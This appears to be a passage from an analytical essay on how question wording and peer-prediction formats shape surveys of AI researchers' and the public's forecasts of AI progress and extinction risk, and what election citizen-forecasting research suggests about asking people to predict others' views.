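The biggest wording effect on record comes from a survey of 912 members of the public, rather than AI experts, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside XPT. Williams describes the respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

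The institute then asked the same pool of people a different question. It showed them about ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in X to give a "1-in-X" chance of outcomes such as human extinction by 2100. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

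The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000 (5% is 1 in 20), and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. By comparison, months of argument in XPT lowered the AI experts' median for AI extinction from 6% to 3%.

The survey can't show what caused the drop, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Either could have a large effect. People who answer in percentages usually choose whole numbers, so someone who considers an event extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% to express that. Odds make smaller probabilities easier to express, and people mostly see them used for lotteries and freak accidents. The examples may have suggested that extinction was comparable to rare events such as being struck by lightning or becoming president. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency of people to move their estimates toward a number they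 have just seen. People were also answering for a second time, and may have taken the list as a hint that their earlier answers were too high.

Four randomly assigned groups would be enough to separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see examples. The organizers could then vary the examples, replacing the lightning example with something like a die landing on five.

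A follow-up by the institute suggests that the examples mattered. In a September 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that the team had removed the smallest probabilities from the list and tried again, and that several people then chose the smallest number left. They may have had no idea how to judge such a risk. Or, as Karger suggested, they may have wanted to say that it was very low and used the list to see what a very low number looked like.

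A percentage heard on its own can also make someone seem more worried than their words suggest. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. By his account, Khan said she had to be an optimist and then put it at about 15%, three times the median among AI researchers.

Examples can also make estimates more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to guess the chance that a person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the truth was around 1 in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, but it shows why the institute can't assume that the answers given with examples are the distorted ones.

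Researchers could use the same method on a larger scale, because they know how often people die from lightning or stings and can check which format brings guesses closest to the truth. Karger told 80,000 Hours that Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment, and that early data from a few hundred people showed some formats were more accurate than others for rare events. There are no death statistics for extinction from AI, so a format that works well for lightning might not work for it. Karger proposed moving toward questions like that in steps, for example by asking about the chance of death by lightning 50 years from now.

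### Whether experts would move as far

A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect was probably smaller among XPT participants because most of the experts had already formed careful views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If odds and examples lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

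The public's first answers are also a reason for doubt. Their 2% for extinction from AI lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. People with no special knowledge gave about the same number as people who had studied the subject, then abandoned it when the question changed. Experts may have had much better reasons for a similar number, but we can't tell from the number alone.

Grace and colleagues discuss the result as a limitation of ESPAI. They accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents "at some scale", though expertise and mathematical training might reduce it. They also argue that further examples are unlikely to lower the answers radically, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. On extinction, the median answer was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot and 5% among those who had thought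 about it little.

This is a weak defense. Grace and colleagues note that worry may lead people to think more about AI. Someone can also think about AI for years without considering the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The table they cite is also doubtful, because it seems to contradict another table in the paper. In the cited table, 71% of those who had thought a lot put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, but in the other, what appears to be the same group has a median of 5%.

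A direct test would take little work, since the organizers would only have to give some of the experts the public's second question. When Karger spoke to 80,000 Hours, the institute had not tried this with experts or superforecasters. In late 2025 a LEAP author wrote that the panel's surveys now included tests of wording and of the setting in which people answer, and that the institute would share more about them later. The same author defended LEAP as a portfolio of many questions, so that no result depends on one phrasing. Asking many questions protects the overall picture, but to measure how far a particular answer moves with the wording, the institute has to put at least two versions of the same question to comparable groups.

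### Levels and trends

Wording effects distort trends less than they distort individual estimates. If one format always makes people say 17 years too many, the error cancels when researchers compare two surveys that used it. Answers that depend heavily on wording can still be highly repeatable when the wording stays the same, and ESPAI answers are stable enough to make such comparisons useful. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, separate groups of respondents estimated the chance that technological progress would become explosively fast within two years of HLMI, and the median was 20% each time.

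The dates have moved more:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance, all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, all four dates moved earlier, and the question format doesn't explain the change. In 2023, even respondents given the format that produced later dates gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 figure. This is good evidence that AI researchers came to expect faster progress, whether or not 2047 is a good forecast.

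The change from 2016 to 2022 is much harder to interpret. The 50% date moved one year earlier for tasks and 26 years later for occupations. Only 97 people answered about occupations in 2016, and many of their curves must have extended far beyond the years they were asked about, so the later date is not good evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic about automating jobs.

Trends in perceived risk also depend on the question. From 2022 to 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" impact from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%. On the direct questions, the mean rose slightly for AI advances in general, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and fell slightly for loss of control, from 20.5% to 19.4%. Only the HLMI question would support a claim that AI researchers became much less worried in 2023.

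Even when the wording stays the same, people may understand it differently. "Every task" may have suggested different things to researchers before and after ChatGPT. LEAP can at least follow the same individuals, which ESPAI doesn't do. The Forecasting Research Institute's eighth survey was the first to repeat a question from the initial survey, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

The date is the less secure of ESPAI's two best-known numbers. Either change of wording moves it by more than 13 years, which is how far researchers' expectations shifted between 2022 and 2023. "2047" therefore means little unless the reader also knows that the question was about tasks and that the figure averages two question formats. The 5% median for extinction seems more stable, since four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. But respondents answered all four in percentages, without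 a list of rare events, so the similar results don't rule out an effect like the one in the public survey.

How much the wording matters depends on the decision. A safety rule worth adopting whenever the risk exceeds 1% would be worth adopting at both 5% and 10%, so a government could ignore the difference between ESPAI's versions. The rule would not be worth adopting at 1 in 30 million, and nobody has shown that experts' estimates would stay above 1% if they had to answer in odds.

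The safest way to compare kinds of question is to keep everything else the same. If organizers ask experts to give their own date for "every task" and then to predict their colleagues' date for "every occupation", a gap of several decades could come entirely from the change from "task" to "occupation". The NLP Community Metasurvey avoided this problem by using the same statement for both kinds of question.

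## How well AI researchers predict one another's views

In 2022, NLP researchers predicted that 47% of their peers would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve "practically any important problem" in the field, but only 17% of respondents who took a side agreed. Scaling means using much the same methods with more data and computing power, and the statement allowed for as much of both as could exist this century. If the organizers had asked only the expected-consensus question, they would have reported that the field was almost evenly split.

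Michael and colleagues asked the same 327 people both questions about the same statement, so a change of wording can't explain the gap. The table shows nine of the survey's 32 statements. The predictions are averages that count each 20-point band as its midpoint, and the agreement figures leave out people who did not take a side.

| Statement, in brief | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
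| Scaling can solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and model accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 37% | 36% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% |
| Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% |
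| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighboring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |

### Accuracy across all 32 statements

Across the survey, the average prediction missed the actual figure by about 12 percentage points. Predicting 50% for every statement would have missed by about 17. The average prediction was on the correct side of 50% for 25 statements, and respondents split evenly on two others. As a group, researchers had a fair idea of which views were popular, but they underestimated how lopsided opinion was. Their average predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%.

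Individual researchers did much worse than the average of their predictions. Michael and colleagues sorted respondents by how confident they were in their predictions, and each group had a mean error of between 18.5 and 20.9 points. Someone who chose the 40–60% band every time would have done better than any of these groups. A person who knew every result and always chose the right band would have been off by only about 5 points, so the width of the bands doesn't explain errors this large.

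Respondents who were "completely confident" had the largest mean error, and those who were "slightly confident" had the smallest. This was the only significant difference between the groups. Only 5% of respondents, or about 16 people, were completely confident, so this is weak evidence that confident respondents predict less accurately. But it gives organizers no reason to trust confident predictions more.

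Even when the average prediction is accurate, many individual predictions can be far off. On government regulation, the average prediction was only six points too low, but 31% of respondents thought fewer than one in five of their peers would agree. On the value of neighboring sciences, only 11% of respondents chose the correct band.

Researchers also misjudged where their peers expected progress to come from. When asked what would produce the next decade's most influential advances, 33% chose better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. This was the most popular answer, but only 12% of respondents had predicted that it would be. Some respondents seem to have misread the expected-consensus question, as some LEAP panelists did theirs. A fifth ranked "Other" as the most popular answer, although only about 3% chose it. Michael and colleagues assumed that these respondents had ranked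 the options backwards, and reversed their answers.

### The close predictions about AGI and catastrophe

The predictions were nearly exact on both AGI statements. Michael and colleagues conclude that NLP researchers know AGI is controversial in their field. This may be right, but people who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle, so they will look well informed whenever the field is split. The average prediction came within five percentage points of actual agreement on eight statements, and on all eight, actual agreement was between 36% and 60%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a tendency to guess near the middle is one reason respondents expected more controversy than there was.

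The catastrophe statement is better evidence that researchers know one another's views, because the average prediction of 37% was well below 50% and almost exactly right. But the average prediction was between 35% and 38% for nine statements, and actual agreement with them ranged from 30% to 51%, so the predictions alone could not have shown that this one was accurate.

Researchers greatly overestimated their colleagues' support for scaling, but they underestimated by 16 percentage points the share who thought AI could plausibly transform society. A reader therefore could not have corrected the predictions by assuming that researchers always overestimate their colleagues' excitement about AI.

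### Predicting probabilities and dates

The Metasurvey shows how well researchers can predict what share of people agree with a statement. Organizers of AI risk surveys more often want a probability or a date. Dreksler and colleagues asked for both in their 2024 survey on AI systems with subjective experience. AI researchers and members of the public gave their own forecasts, then predicted each group's median answer. Respondents given fixed dates predicted the probability for 2034, and those given fixed probabilities predicted the year for a 50% chance. The figures in the table are medians.

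| | For AI researchers | For the US public |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance by 2034** | | |
| The group's own answer | 25% | 30% |
| AI researchers' prediction | 50% | 50% |
| The public's prediction | 50% | 40% |
| **Year for a 50% chance** | | |
| The group's own answer | 2050 | 2050 |
| AI researchers' prediction | 2050 | 2040 |
| The public's prediction | 2035 | 2050 |

Whether AI researchers seem to know one another's views depends on the format of the question. When predictions were given as percentages, the researchers' median prediction for their colleagues was twice the true figure and no better than the public's. When predictions were given in years, the researchers' median was exactly right, while the public's was 15 years too early.

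The two predictions about colleagues also contradict each other. If the median researcher gives a 50% chance by 2034, then at least half of researchers reach 50% by that year, so the median year for a 50% chance can't be 2050. Different people made the two predictions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the question format shifted the group's prediction of its own views by 16 years. Wording evidently affects predictions about colleagues as well as answers to belief questions. The researchers' own answers are easier to reconcile, since 25% by 2034 and 50% by 2050 could lie on a single curve.

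Dreksler and colleagues don't know whether the errors come from the format or from something particular to the subject. People may write 50% when they have no idea, which would explain why researchers gave that figure for both their colleagues and the public, and why the public gave it for researchers. No year is as obvious a choice for someone with no idea, but 2050 is a very round number, and the researchers may have been lucky that it was also the true median.

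The average predictions were less extreme. The mean percentage researchers predicted for their colleagues was 44%, still far above the true median of 25%. The mean year they predicted was 2074, which Dreksler and colleagues found to be significantly later than 2050. But a few very late dates can raise a mean without affecting the median, so this is poor evidence that the typical researcher expected colleagues to give late dates.

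Experts predicted their peers' views more accurately in a related survey. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts to forecast how widely the public would believe in digital minds (computer systems with subjective experience) and to predict their peers' median forecast. Specialists in AI research and policy predicted 53.9% on average, and the actual median was 57.5%. Professional forecasters predicted 57.5%, and the actual median was 64%. Researchers who study digital minds had the largest gap, predicting 46.6% when the median was 55%.

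All four groups in that survey predicted too low a figure, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four errors would all be in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The actual medians were between 55% and 66%, close enough to 50% that even uninformed guesses would not have been far off. The only relevant consideration participants mentioned was that their peers' answers would depend on when those peers expected AGI, so predicting a colleague's answer to one question can require guessing their answer to another.

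### How much researchers think they disagree

When Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

In Adamczewski's analysis, half of the experts put the chance of human-level AI by 2048 at either 1% or less or 60% or more, yet only a tenth of respondents thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher. Many may have assumed that their colleagues thought much as they did.

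"A moderate amount" of disagreement has no fixed size, and someone used to fierce arguments about AI might use the phrase for a difference of 30 years. Grace and colleagues could check whether the answers match actual disagreement by comparing each person's answer with the gap between that person's forecast date and the group's middle date. If the people who said "not much" were no closer to the middle date than the others, they would have had little idea where it was.

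Grace and colleagues also asked the same respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. More than half answered "to a large extent" (44%) or "almost entirely" (10.7%), while 16.2% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". Yet between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

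A researcher could consistently hold both views if they thought the public was worried for bad reasons and experts for good ones. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the public in mind. Some respondents may instead not have known how many of their own colleagues were worried. The question did not specify whose concerns it meant, so the answers don't show which explanation applies.

### Why researchers misjudge their colleagues

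Researchers don't hear from a random sample of their colleagues. They learn what their field thinks from conference talks, social media and the people they work with, and those who hold a view strongly tend to talk about it more. If the 17% who believed in scaling had each brought up the subject four times as often as everyone else, they would have made 4 × 17 / (4 × 17 + 83) = 45% of all the remarks about it. A colleague who judged opinion by those remarks would have come close to the average prediction of 47%.

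Michael and colleagues offer a similar explanation for several errors. Large language models were getting a lot of attention in 2022, and about three-quarters of respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter. The explanation also fits a dispute over whether to restrict authors from sharing papers during anonymous review. Opponents argued their case on Twitter, and respondents expected an even split, but 63% favored the restrictions. Respondents also underestimated how many of them thought NLP research had been good for the world, predicting 73% when the actual figure was 89%, perhaps because critics are more vocal than satisfied people.

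What researchers publish can also mislead their colleagues about what they believe. For example, authors may report benchmark scores because they expect reviewers to want them. If most papers report such scores, readers will naturally conclude that most authors value benchmarks. Michael and colleagues warn that young researchers may avoid a topic they consider important if they believe the field doesn't value it. Their silence would then help convince others that nobody cares about the topic, and this mistaken belief could last for years.

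People also spend more time with colleagues who resemble them. Among women, 65% thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, compared with 42% of men. On average, respondents predicted that 38% of the field would agree, which is much closer to the men's answer. Both men and women may have formed their picture of the field mostly from men, who were two-thirds of respondents. A more direct test would compare the predictions of people who agreed with a statement with those of people who disagreed. If each side expected more support for its own view than the other side did, spending time with similar colleagues would be a likely reason, though people may also assume that others think as they do.

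Some of the apparent prediction error may come from the survey's sample. Respondents were predicting the views of all 6,323 active researchers, but only about 5% of those researchers took part. Of the respondents, 73% were academics and 22% worked in industry. The two groups differed on whether private companies have too much influence on the field: 82% of academics agreed, but only 58% of industry researchers did. On average, respondents predicted 61% agreement with this statement, and 77% of respondents agreed. If half of the field worked in industry, true agreement would be about 70%, and the error would shrink from 16 points to 9.

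The same correction would not make every prediction accurate. Even in industry, 68% of researchers wanted the field to draw more on neighboring sciences, well above the predicted 53%. The prediction about scaling would be right only if about 49% of the researchers who did not take part agreed with the statement, nearly three times the share among participants. People who work on large models in industry may well have been less likely to respond, but such a large difference between participants and nonparticipants would be surprising.

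Sampling can also make a prediction look more accurate than it was. Respondents predicted that 49% of the field would agree that a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, and 51% of respondents agreed. But Americans made up 58% of the sample and only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Since 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, a more representative sample would probably have agreed less often, and the prediction would have been too high.

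The wording of the scaling statement may also have contributed. It was extreme, because it covered *any* important problem and ruled out new techniques. Respondents may have read it carefully when giving their own view, but then predicted how colleagues would react to the general idea that bigger models are better. Michael and colleagues argue that any vagueness in a statement should affect both questions equally. This would not be true if people read a statement more loosely when predicting other people's answers.

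Michael and colleagues and Dreksler and colleagues both asked respondents for their own views before asking them to predict other people's. Respondents who have just given their own answer may use it as a starting point for their prediction, or may try to set themselves apart from the crowd. Survey organizers could test for these effects by randomly assigning some experts to give only their own belief about a risk and others to predict only their colleagues' median answer. The second group would make its predictions without having just stated a belief, and comparing the two groups' answers would show how much a headline figure depends on the kind of question.

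### Being right about colleagues and being right about AI

A researcher who predicted that 17% of the field would agree with the statement about scaling would have been correct, but the other 83% could still be wrong about scaling. Judging the statement itself requires evidence about how models perform, not a count of opinions. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that larger amounts of training data had continued to improve performance, though the best models also used new techniques.

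If *g* is the average guess about what colleagues believe, *b* is what they believe on average, and *t* is the truth, then

*g* − *t* = (*g* − *b*) + (*b* − *t*).

The first term on the right is the error about colleagues' views, and the second is the colleagues' error about the world. The two can add up or cancel out. Suppose experts give an AI milestone a 25% chance of happening by a certain date and guess that their colleagues would give it 50%. If it happens, the guess has a squared error of 0.25 and the experts' own forecast has one of 0.56, so the guess is the more accurate forecast even though it was 25 percentage points too high as an estimate of the consensus. If the milestone does not happen, the squared errors are 0.25 and 0.06, and the experts' own forecast is more accurate.

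This matters because AI experts have recently underestimated progress. If they had also overestimated how fast their colleagues expected progress to be, their guesses about their colleagues' forecasts could have been closer to the actual outcome than their own forecasts were. That accuracy would have come from a lucky mistake, so it would not show that experts know their field's collective wisdom.

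One statement in the Metasurvey was that at least one of the five most-cited NLP systems in 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of research in linguistics or cognitive science. Respondents predicted, on average, that 42% would agree, which was 19 points too low, since 61% did. This surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought that even the most-cited systems of 2022 did not meet the standard. Whether the 61% were right about NLP itself will depend on which systems are most cited in 2030.

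## What election forecasting shows about expectations and preferences

Election pollsters usually ask people whom they will vote for, but since the 1930s some have also asked who will win. Forecasts based on the second question, which political scientists call *citizen forecasts*, have usually been more accurate than those based on the first. AI experts might also forecast better if they predicted what other people think instead of stating their own views, but whether the election evidence supports this depends on why citizen forecasts work and which AI question they correspond to.

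### American and British elections

The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey series, asked the same people who they intended to vote for and who they expected to win, typically a month before a presidential election. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) found little difference between the two questions in how often they predicted the national winner. From 1952 to 2008, most respondents expected the eventual winner to win in 12 of 15 elections, and most intended to vote for the winner in 11.

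Fifteen elections are too few to support firm conclusions, so Rothschild and Wolfers also analyzed state results. In ten of the elections, the surveys also asked which candidate would carry the respondent's own state, which gave them 345 state races. Expectations correctly predicted the winner in 279 races (80.9%) and voting intentions in 239 (69.3%). When the two disagreed, expectations were right about three times out of four.

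Part of this gap comes from small samples. The average state had 38 respondents, and in a group that small, a majority will often favor the loser by chance. Rothschild and Wolfers also collected every poll they could find, from any country, that asked both questions, and these typically had about 1,000 respondents. In the last 90 days before an election, the expectation question predicted the winner 83.4% of the time and the intention question 75.7%. In American races alone, the gap was smaller, at 84.9% to 81.3%.

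In polls taken more than 180 days before an election, expectations were right 47.8% of the time and intentions 62.9%. Rothschild and Wolfers weren't sure why expectations did so much worse. But 86 of the 205 early polls concerned two Australian elections, and expectations were right in only 24% of those polls. Without them, expectations would have been slightly ahead, at 65% to 61%, so the result is poor evidence that expectations fail over long periods.

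Graefe's *Asking voters who they think will win* (2014) examined the last 100 days before each of the seven US presidential elections from 1988 to 2012. Voters' expectations predicted winners and vote shares more accurately than intention polls, prediction markets, experts or statistical models. Their error was less than half that of intention polls. The improvement over prediction markets was only 6%, according to *US 2024 -> Expectations* by PollyVote, a project that combines election forecasts. This small difference makes sense because people who bet on an election are also predicting who will win.

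To predict vote shares, forecasters have to convert the number of people who expect a candidate to win. In 2012, for example, an average of 60.3% of respondents with an opinion expected Barack Obama to win. In Leonhardt and Wolfers (2012), *Q & A on Forecasting Based on Voter Expectations*, Wolfers explained that this meant neither that Obama would get 60% of the vote nor that he had a 60% chance of winning. LEAP's first report confused similar quantities 13 years later. PollyVote uses an equation estimated from surveys going back to 1932:

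*V* = 41.4 + 15.9 × *E*,

where *E* is the share of respondents, from 0 to 1, who expect the party in power to win, and *V* is that party's percentage of the two-party vote. If 60% expect a win, the forecast is 50.9%. If everyone does, it is 57.3%.

British elections are harder to forecast because several parties win seats. Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck, in *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, found 449 months between 1950 and 2017 with polls of both expectations and intentions. They fitted their equations to elections up to 1983 and forecast the 1987 election, then added each election's result to their data before forecasting the next. This left 230 months for testing. Forecasts based on expectations identified the winning party in 80% of those months, compared with 73% when the same equation used intentions. The average error in parties' seat shares was 3.9 percentage points for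 expectations and 4.9 for intentions.

| Election | Months tested | Expectations right | Intentions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 42 | 100% | 100% |
| 1992 | 36 | 100% | 100% |
| 1997 | 34 | 15% | 62% |
| 2001 | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 2005 | 13 | 100% | 92% |
| 2010 | 46 | 61% | 59% |
| 2015 | 46 | 100% | 37% |
| 2017 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

Expectations picked winners more often than intentions only because of the 2015 election. Without it, intentions would have been right in 82% of months and expectations in 75%. Forty-six correct months before one election also amount to only one good forecast. The evidence on seat shares is broader, because expectations had the smaller error in six of the eight elections. Expectations did worst before the 1997 election, which Labour won in a landslide after four defeats in a row. Many voters may have found a Labour victory hard to believe even when the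 polls pointed to one.

### The friends model

Rothschild and Wolfers explain the advantage of expectations by what voters know about one another. Suppose 55% of voters support the Democrat. One randomly chosen voter's own choice points to the winner 55% of the time. If she knows how 21 friends will vote, and they are a random sample of the electorate, the chance that at least 11 of them support the winner is

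Σ C(21, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(21−*k*), summed from *k* = 11 to 21, which is about 68%.

If a pollster asks 39 such voters for their own choices, a majority will favor the winner about 74% of the time. If the pollster instead asks each voter which candidate most of her friends support, and no two of the voters have friends in common, a majority will name the winner about 99% of the time, because the 39 answers in effect draw on 819 votes.

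Nobody observed the respondents asking their friends. Rothschild and Wolfers inferred the number from how strongly expectations followed the results. If each person's expectation came from a random sample of *n* voters, and a candidate's true support was *v*, the share of people expecting that candidate to win would be about

Φ(2√*n* × (*v* − 0.5)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger *n* makes people better informed, so the share moves away from 50% faster as the race becomes more one-sided. The survey answers fit *n* = 11, or the respondent and ten friends. With 55% support, this predicts that about 63% of people will expect the right winner.

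Rothschild and Wolfers (2011) reported ten friends in the abstract of an earlier version. They later raised the number to about twenty because friends tend to vote alike, so more of them are needed to provide the same information. In a survey after the 2000 election, slightly less than half of the variation in votes was shared within people's social circles.

The figure of twenty looks doubtful, however. Rothschild and Wolfers measured the correlation between individual friends' votes, but their formula requires the share of the error in a whole circle's average that comes from a common cause. Under the standard formula for correlated samples, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), twenty friends with a correlation of 0.45 provide only about as much information as two independent ones, unless respondents know which way their friends lean and allow for it. The safer conclusion is that respondents knew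 about as much as they would have learned from a random sample of eleven voters, whatever the source of their knowledge.

### Overlapping friends and shared news

The gain is smaller when friends vote alike. If the 21 friends are seven families of three, and each family votes as a block, the voter has only seven independent observations, and the majority of the friends is right 61% of the time instead of 68%.

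Overlap between respondents' friends reduces the poll's accuracy more. If all 39 people in the poll have the same 21 friends, they will all give the same answer, and it will be right 68% of the time, which is no better than asking one of them.

News has the same effect. If everyone repeats one commentator who picks the winner 70% of the time, a poll of a thousand people will also be right 70% of the time. Rothschild and Wolfers looked for signs of this in close races, where people who relied only on the same news would all expect the same winner, and found that respondents disagreed widely. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated that only about 14% of the variation in expectations not explained by the actual result was common to everyone in a race.

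Even with an error correlation of 0.14, averaging any number of forecasts can't reduce the typical error below √0.14, or about 37%, of one person's.

Disagreement also doesn't prove that people have private information, because their expectations may reflect the results they hope for. In the state surveys, 71% of voters expected their own candidate to carry the state. Some of this tendency is reasonable, since a person's own vote and those of like-minded friends are evidence of how the state will vote. But the friends model accounts for only about half the gap between what Democrats and Republicans expected. Wishful thinking could explain some of the rest.

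This link between people's expectations and their party can make a poll of expectations little more than a count of each party's supporters. In Bright Line Watch's *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024* (2024), 90% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans expected their own candidate to win the presidential election. If the two parties were equally large, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 13% = 51.5% of their supporters would expect a Democratic victory, close to the 50% who were Democrats.

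### When expectations pointed the wrong way

In September 1948, Gallup asked Americans how they would vote, and Thomas Dewey led President Harry Truman by only 46% to 40%. But 56% expected Dewey to carry their state, and 25% expected Truman to. The conventional wisdom was that Dewey would win the election, but Truman won.

Many studies of citizen forecasting use elections whose results the researchers already knew. Murr and Lewis-Beck (2020), in *Citizen Forecasting 2020*, counted only two earlier papers that had used the method to forecast a national election in advance. Forecasts published in advance are a stricter test, and their recent record in the United States is mixed.

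Five days before the 2016 US presidential election, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck (2016) published a forecast titled *Using citizen forecasts we predict that ... Hillary Clinton will be the next president*. They had asked 595 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who would win. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 74.8% said Clinton. From this, Murr and colleagues predicted that she would win 54.4% of the two-party vote and 362 of the 538 votes in the Electoral College, which chooses the president. Clinton won 51.1% of the two-party vote but lost the Electoral College.

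*Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) reports more favorable results for citizen forecasts. Over the last 100 days, an average of many citizen forecasts missed Clinton's share of the two-party vote by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for combined polls of voting intentions and 4.8 for a prediction market. But a constant forecast of 50% would also have missed by 1.1 points. The equation for converting expectations into vote shares keeps forecasts near 50%, so they are bound to look accurate in a close race. Graefe and colleagues knew of no forecast by any method that had anticipated Clinton winning the popular vote and losing the presidency.

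Four months earlier, the United Kingdom had voted to leave the European Union, with almost 52% choosing Leave. In a poll by Michael Ashcroft that ended on the day of the vote, 70% expected Remain to win and 30% expected Leave to win, according to What UK Thinks' *When the referendum is held on 23 June* (2016). In Good Authority's *Here's why pollsters and pundits got Brexit wrong* (2016), the political scientist Chris Hanretty calculated that the final polls of voting intention averaged 51% for Remain. The pollster John Curtice told DW that two of the final polls had put Leave ahead.

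Hanretty noted that many forecasters had expected undecided voters to drift toward the status quo. This had happened in earlier referendums, but apparently not in the Brexit referendum. This belief helps explain why betting markets gave Leave only a 23% chance on the morning of the vote, even though the polls were so close. Forecasters who shared it would all have been wrong in the same direction, so adding more of them would not have corrected the error.

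In some 2024 polls, more people again expected the eventual loser to win than the eventual winner. Civiqs' *Most Voters Expect a Close Presidential Election, Decided Quickly* (2024) reported that 45% of voters expected Kamala Harris to win, 42% expected Donald Trump to win and 13% were unsure. In a Georgia poll cited by *Voters Expect Harris to Win*, respondents preferred Trump by 3 points but, by an 11-point margin, expected Harris to win. Trump won Georgia and the presidency. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's review, *2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), found that published polls had given a largely accurate picture of a close race.

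The older evidence still favors expectations. Graefe and colleagues found that a majority expected the right winner in 89% of 217 surveys from 1932 to 2012. But many of those elections were easy to call. Forecasters most need help with the hard cases, and citizen forecasts were wrong about both the Brexit vote and the 2016 presidential election.

### Asking about friends and neighbors

Pollsters can also ask directly for the information that the friends model assumes people have. A *social-circle question* asks what percentage of a respondent's friends, family and other acquaintances will vote for each candidate. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) found that such questions predicted the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections better than people's own voting intentions did.

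*Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, reports that by January 2025 Mirta Galesic's team had found in eight elections that the social-circle question was more accurate than asking people their own intentions. In Austria's 2024 election, the average error across parties was 1.9 points for the social-circle question and 3 for people's own intentions, though the survey came too late for the team to publish a forecast. In the American and Austrian elections of 2024, asking what percentage of *all* voters would choose each candidate worked slightly better than the social-circle question.

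Galesic suggests that social-circle questions cover people who don't answer polls, capture the pressure friends put on undecided voters, and let respondents report support for a candidate they would be embarrassed to admit supporting. Galesic (2020) reported that questions about other people's votes had predicted the popular vote better than the traditional question. Answers to the same questions suggested that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College, but he lost it.

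Neighbors' votes are harder to judge than friends' votes. Before the 2024 election, a French investor known as Théo, who won a fortune betting on Trump, paid YouGov to ask people in three swing states how they thought their neighbors would vote. In Michigan, according to results published by The Free Press, respondents favored Harris by 49% to 46% but thought their neighbors favored Trump by 52% to 37%. The reported figures for neighbors were almost identical in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

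Trump won each of the three states by less than two points. Answers to the neighbor question pointed to the right winner but overstated his margin by about 13 points or more in each state. Estimates based on people's own intentions were off by less than five. YouGov found that Trump supporters, especially those in more Democratic areas, described their neighborhoods less accurately than Harris supporters did.

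The same bet would have failed in 2020. In Gelman (2024), *Polling by asking people about their neighbors*, a reader recalls two Fox News polls from that year in which people thought their neighbors favored Trump, by 5 points in August and 11 in October. Joe Biden won the election. In a 2022 Marist College poll on the U.S. House elections, the parties were roughly even in respondents' own voting intentions, but Republicans led by 12 points when respondents were asked about their friends, family and coworkers. Gelman describes that 12-point lead as far off.

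Gelman suggests that Republicans may have talked about politics more openly than Democrats, or had more friends. If the electorate is evenly split but Republicans have 12 friends for every 10 that Democrats have, and people choose friends without regard to party, about 54.5% of the friends respondents think of will be Republicans, a lead of 9 points.

### Which AI question corresponds to "who will win?"

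The table matches the election questions to questions about AI.

| Kind of question | In an election | In a survey about AI risk |
|---|---|---|
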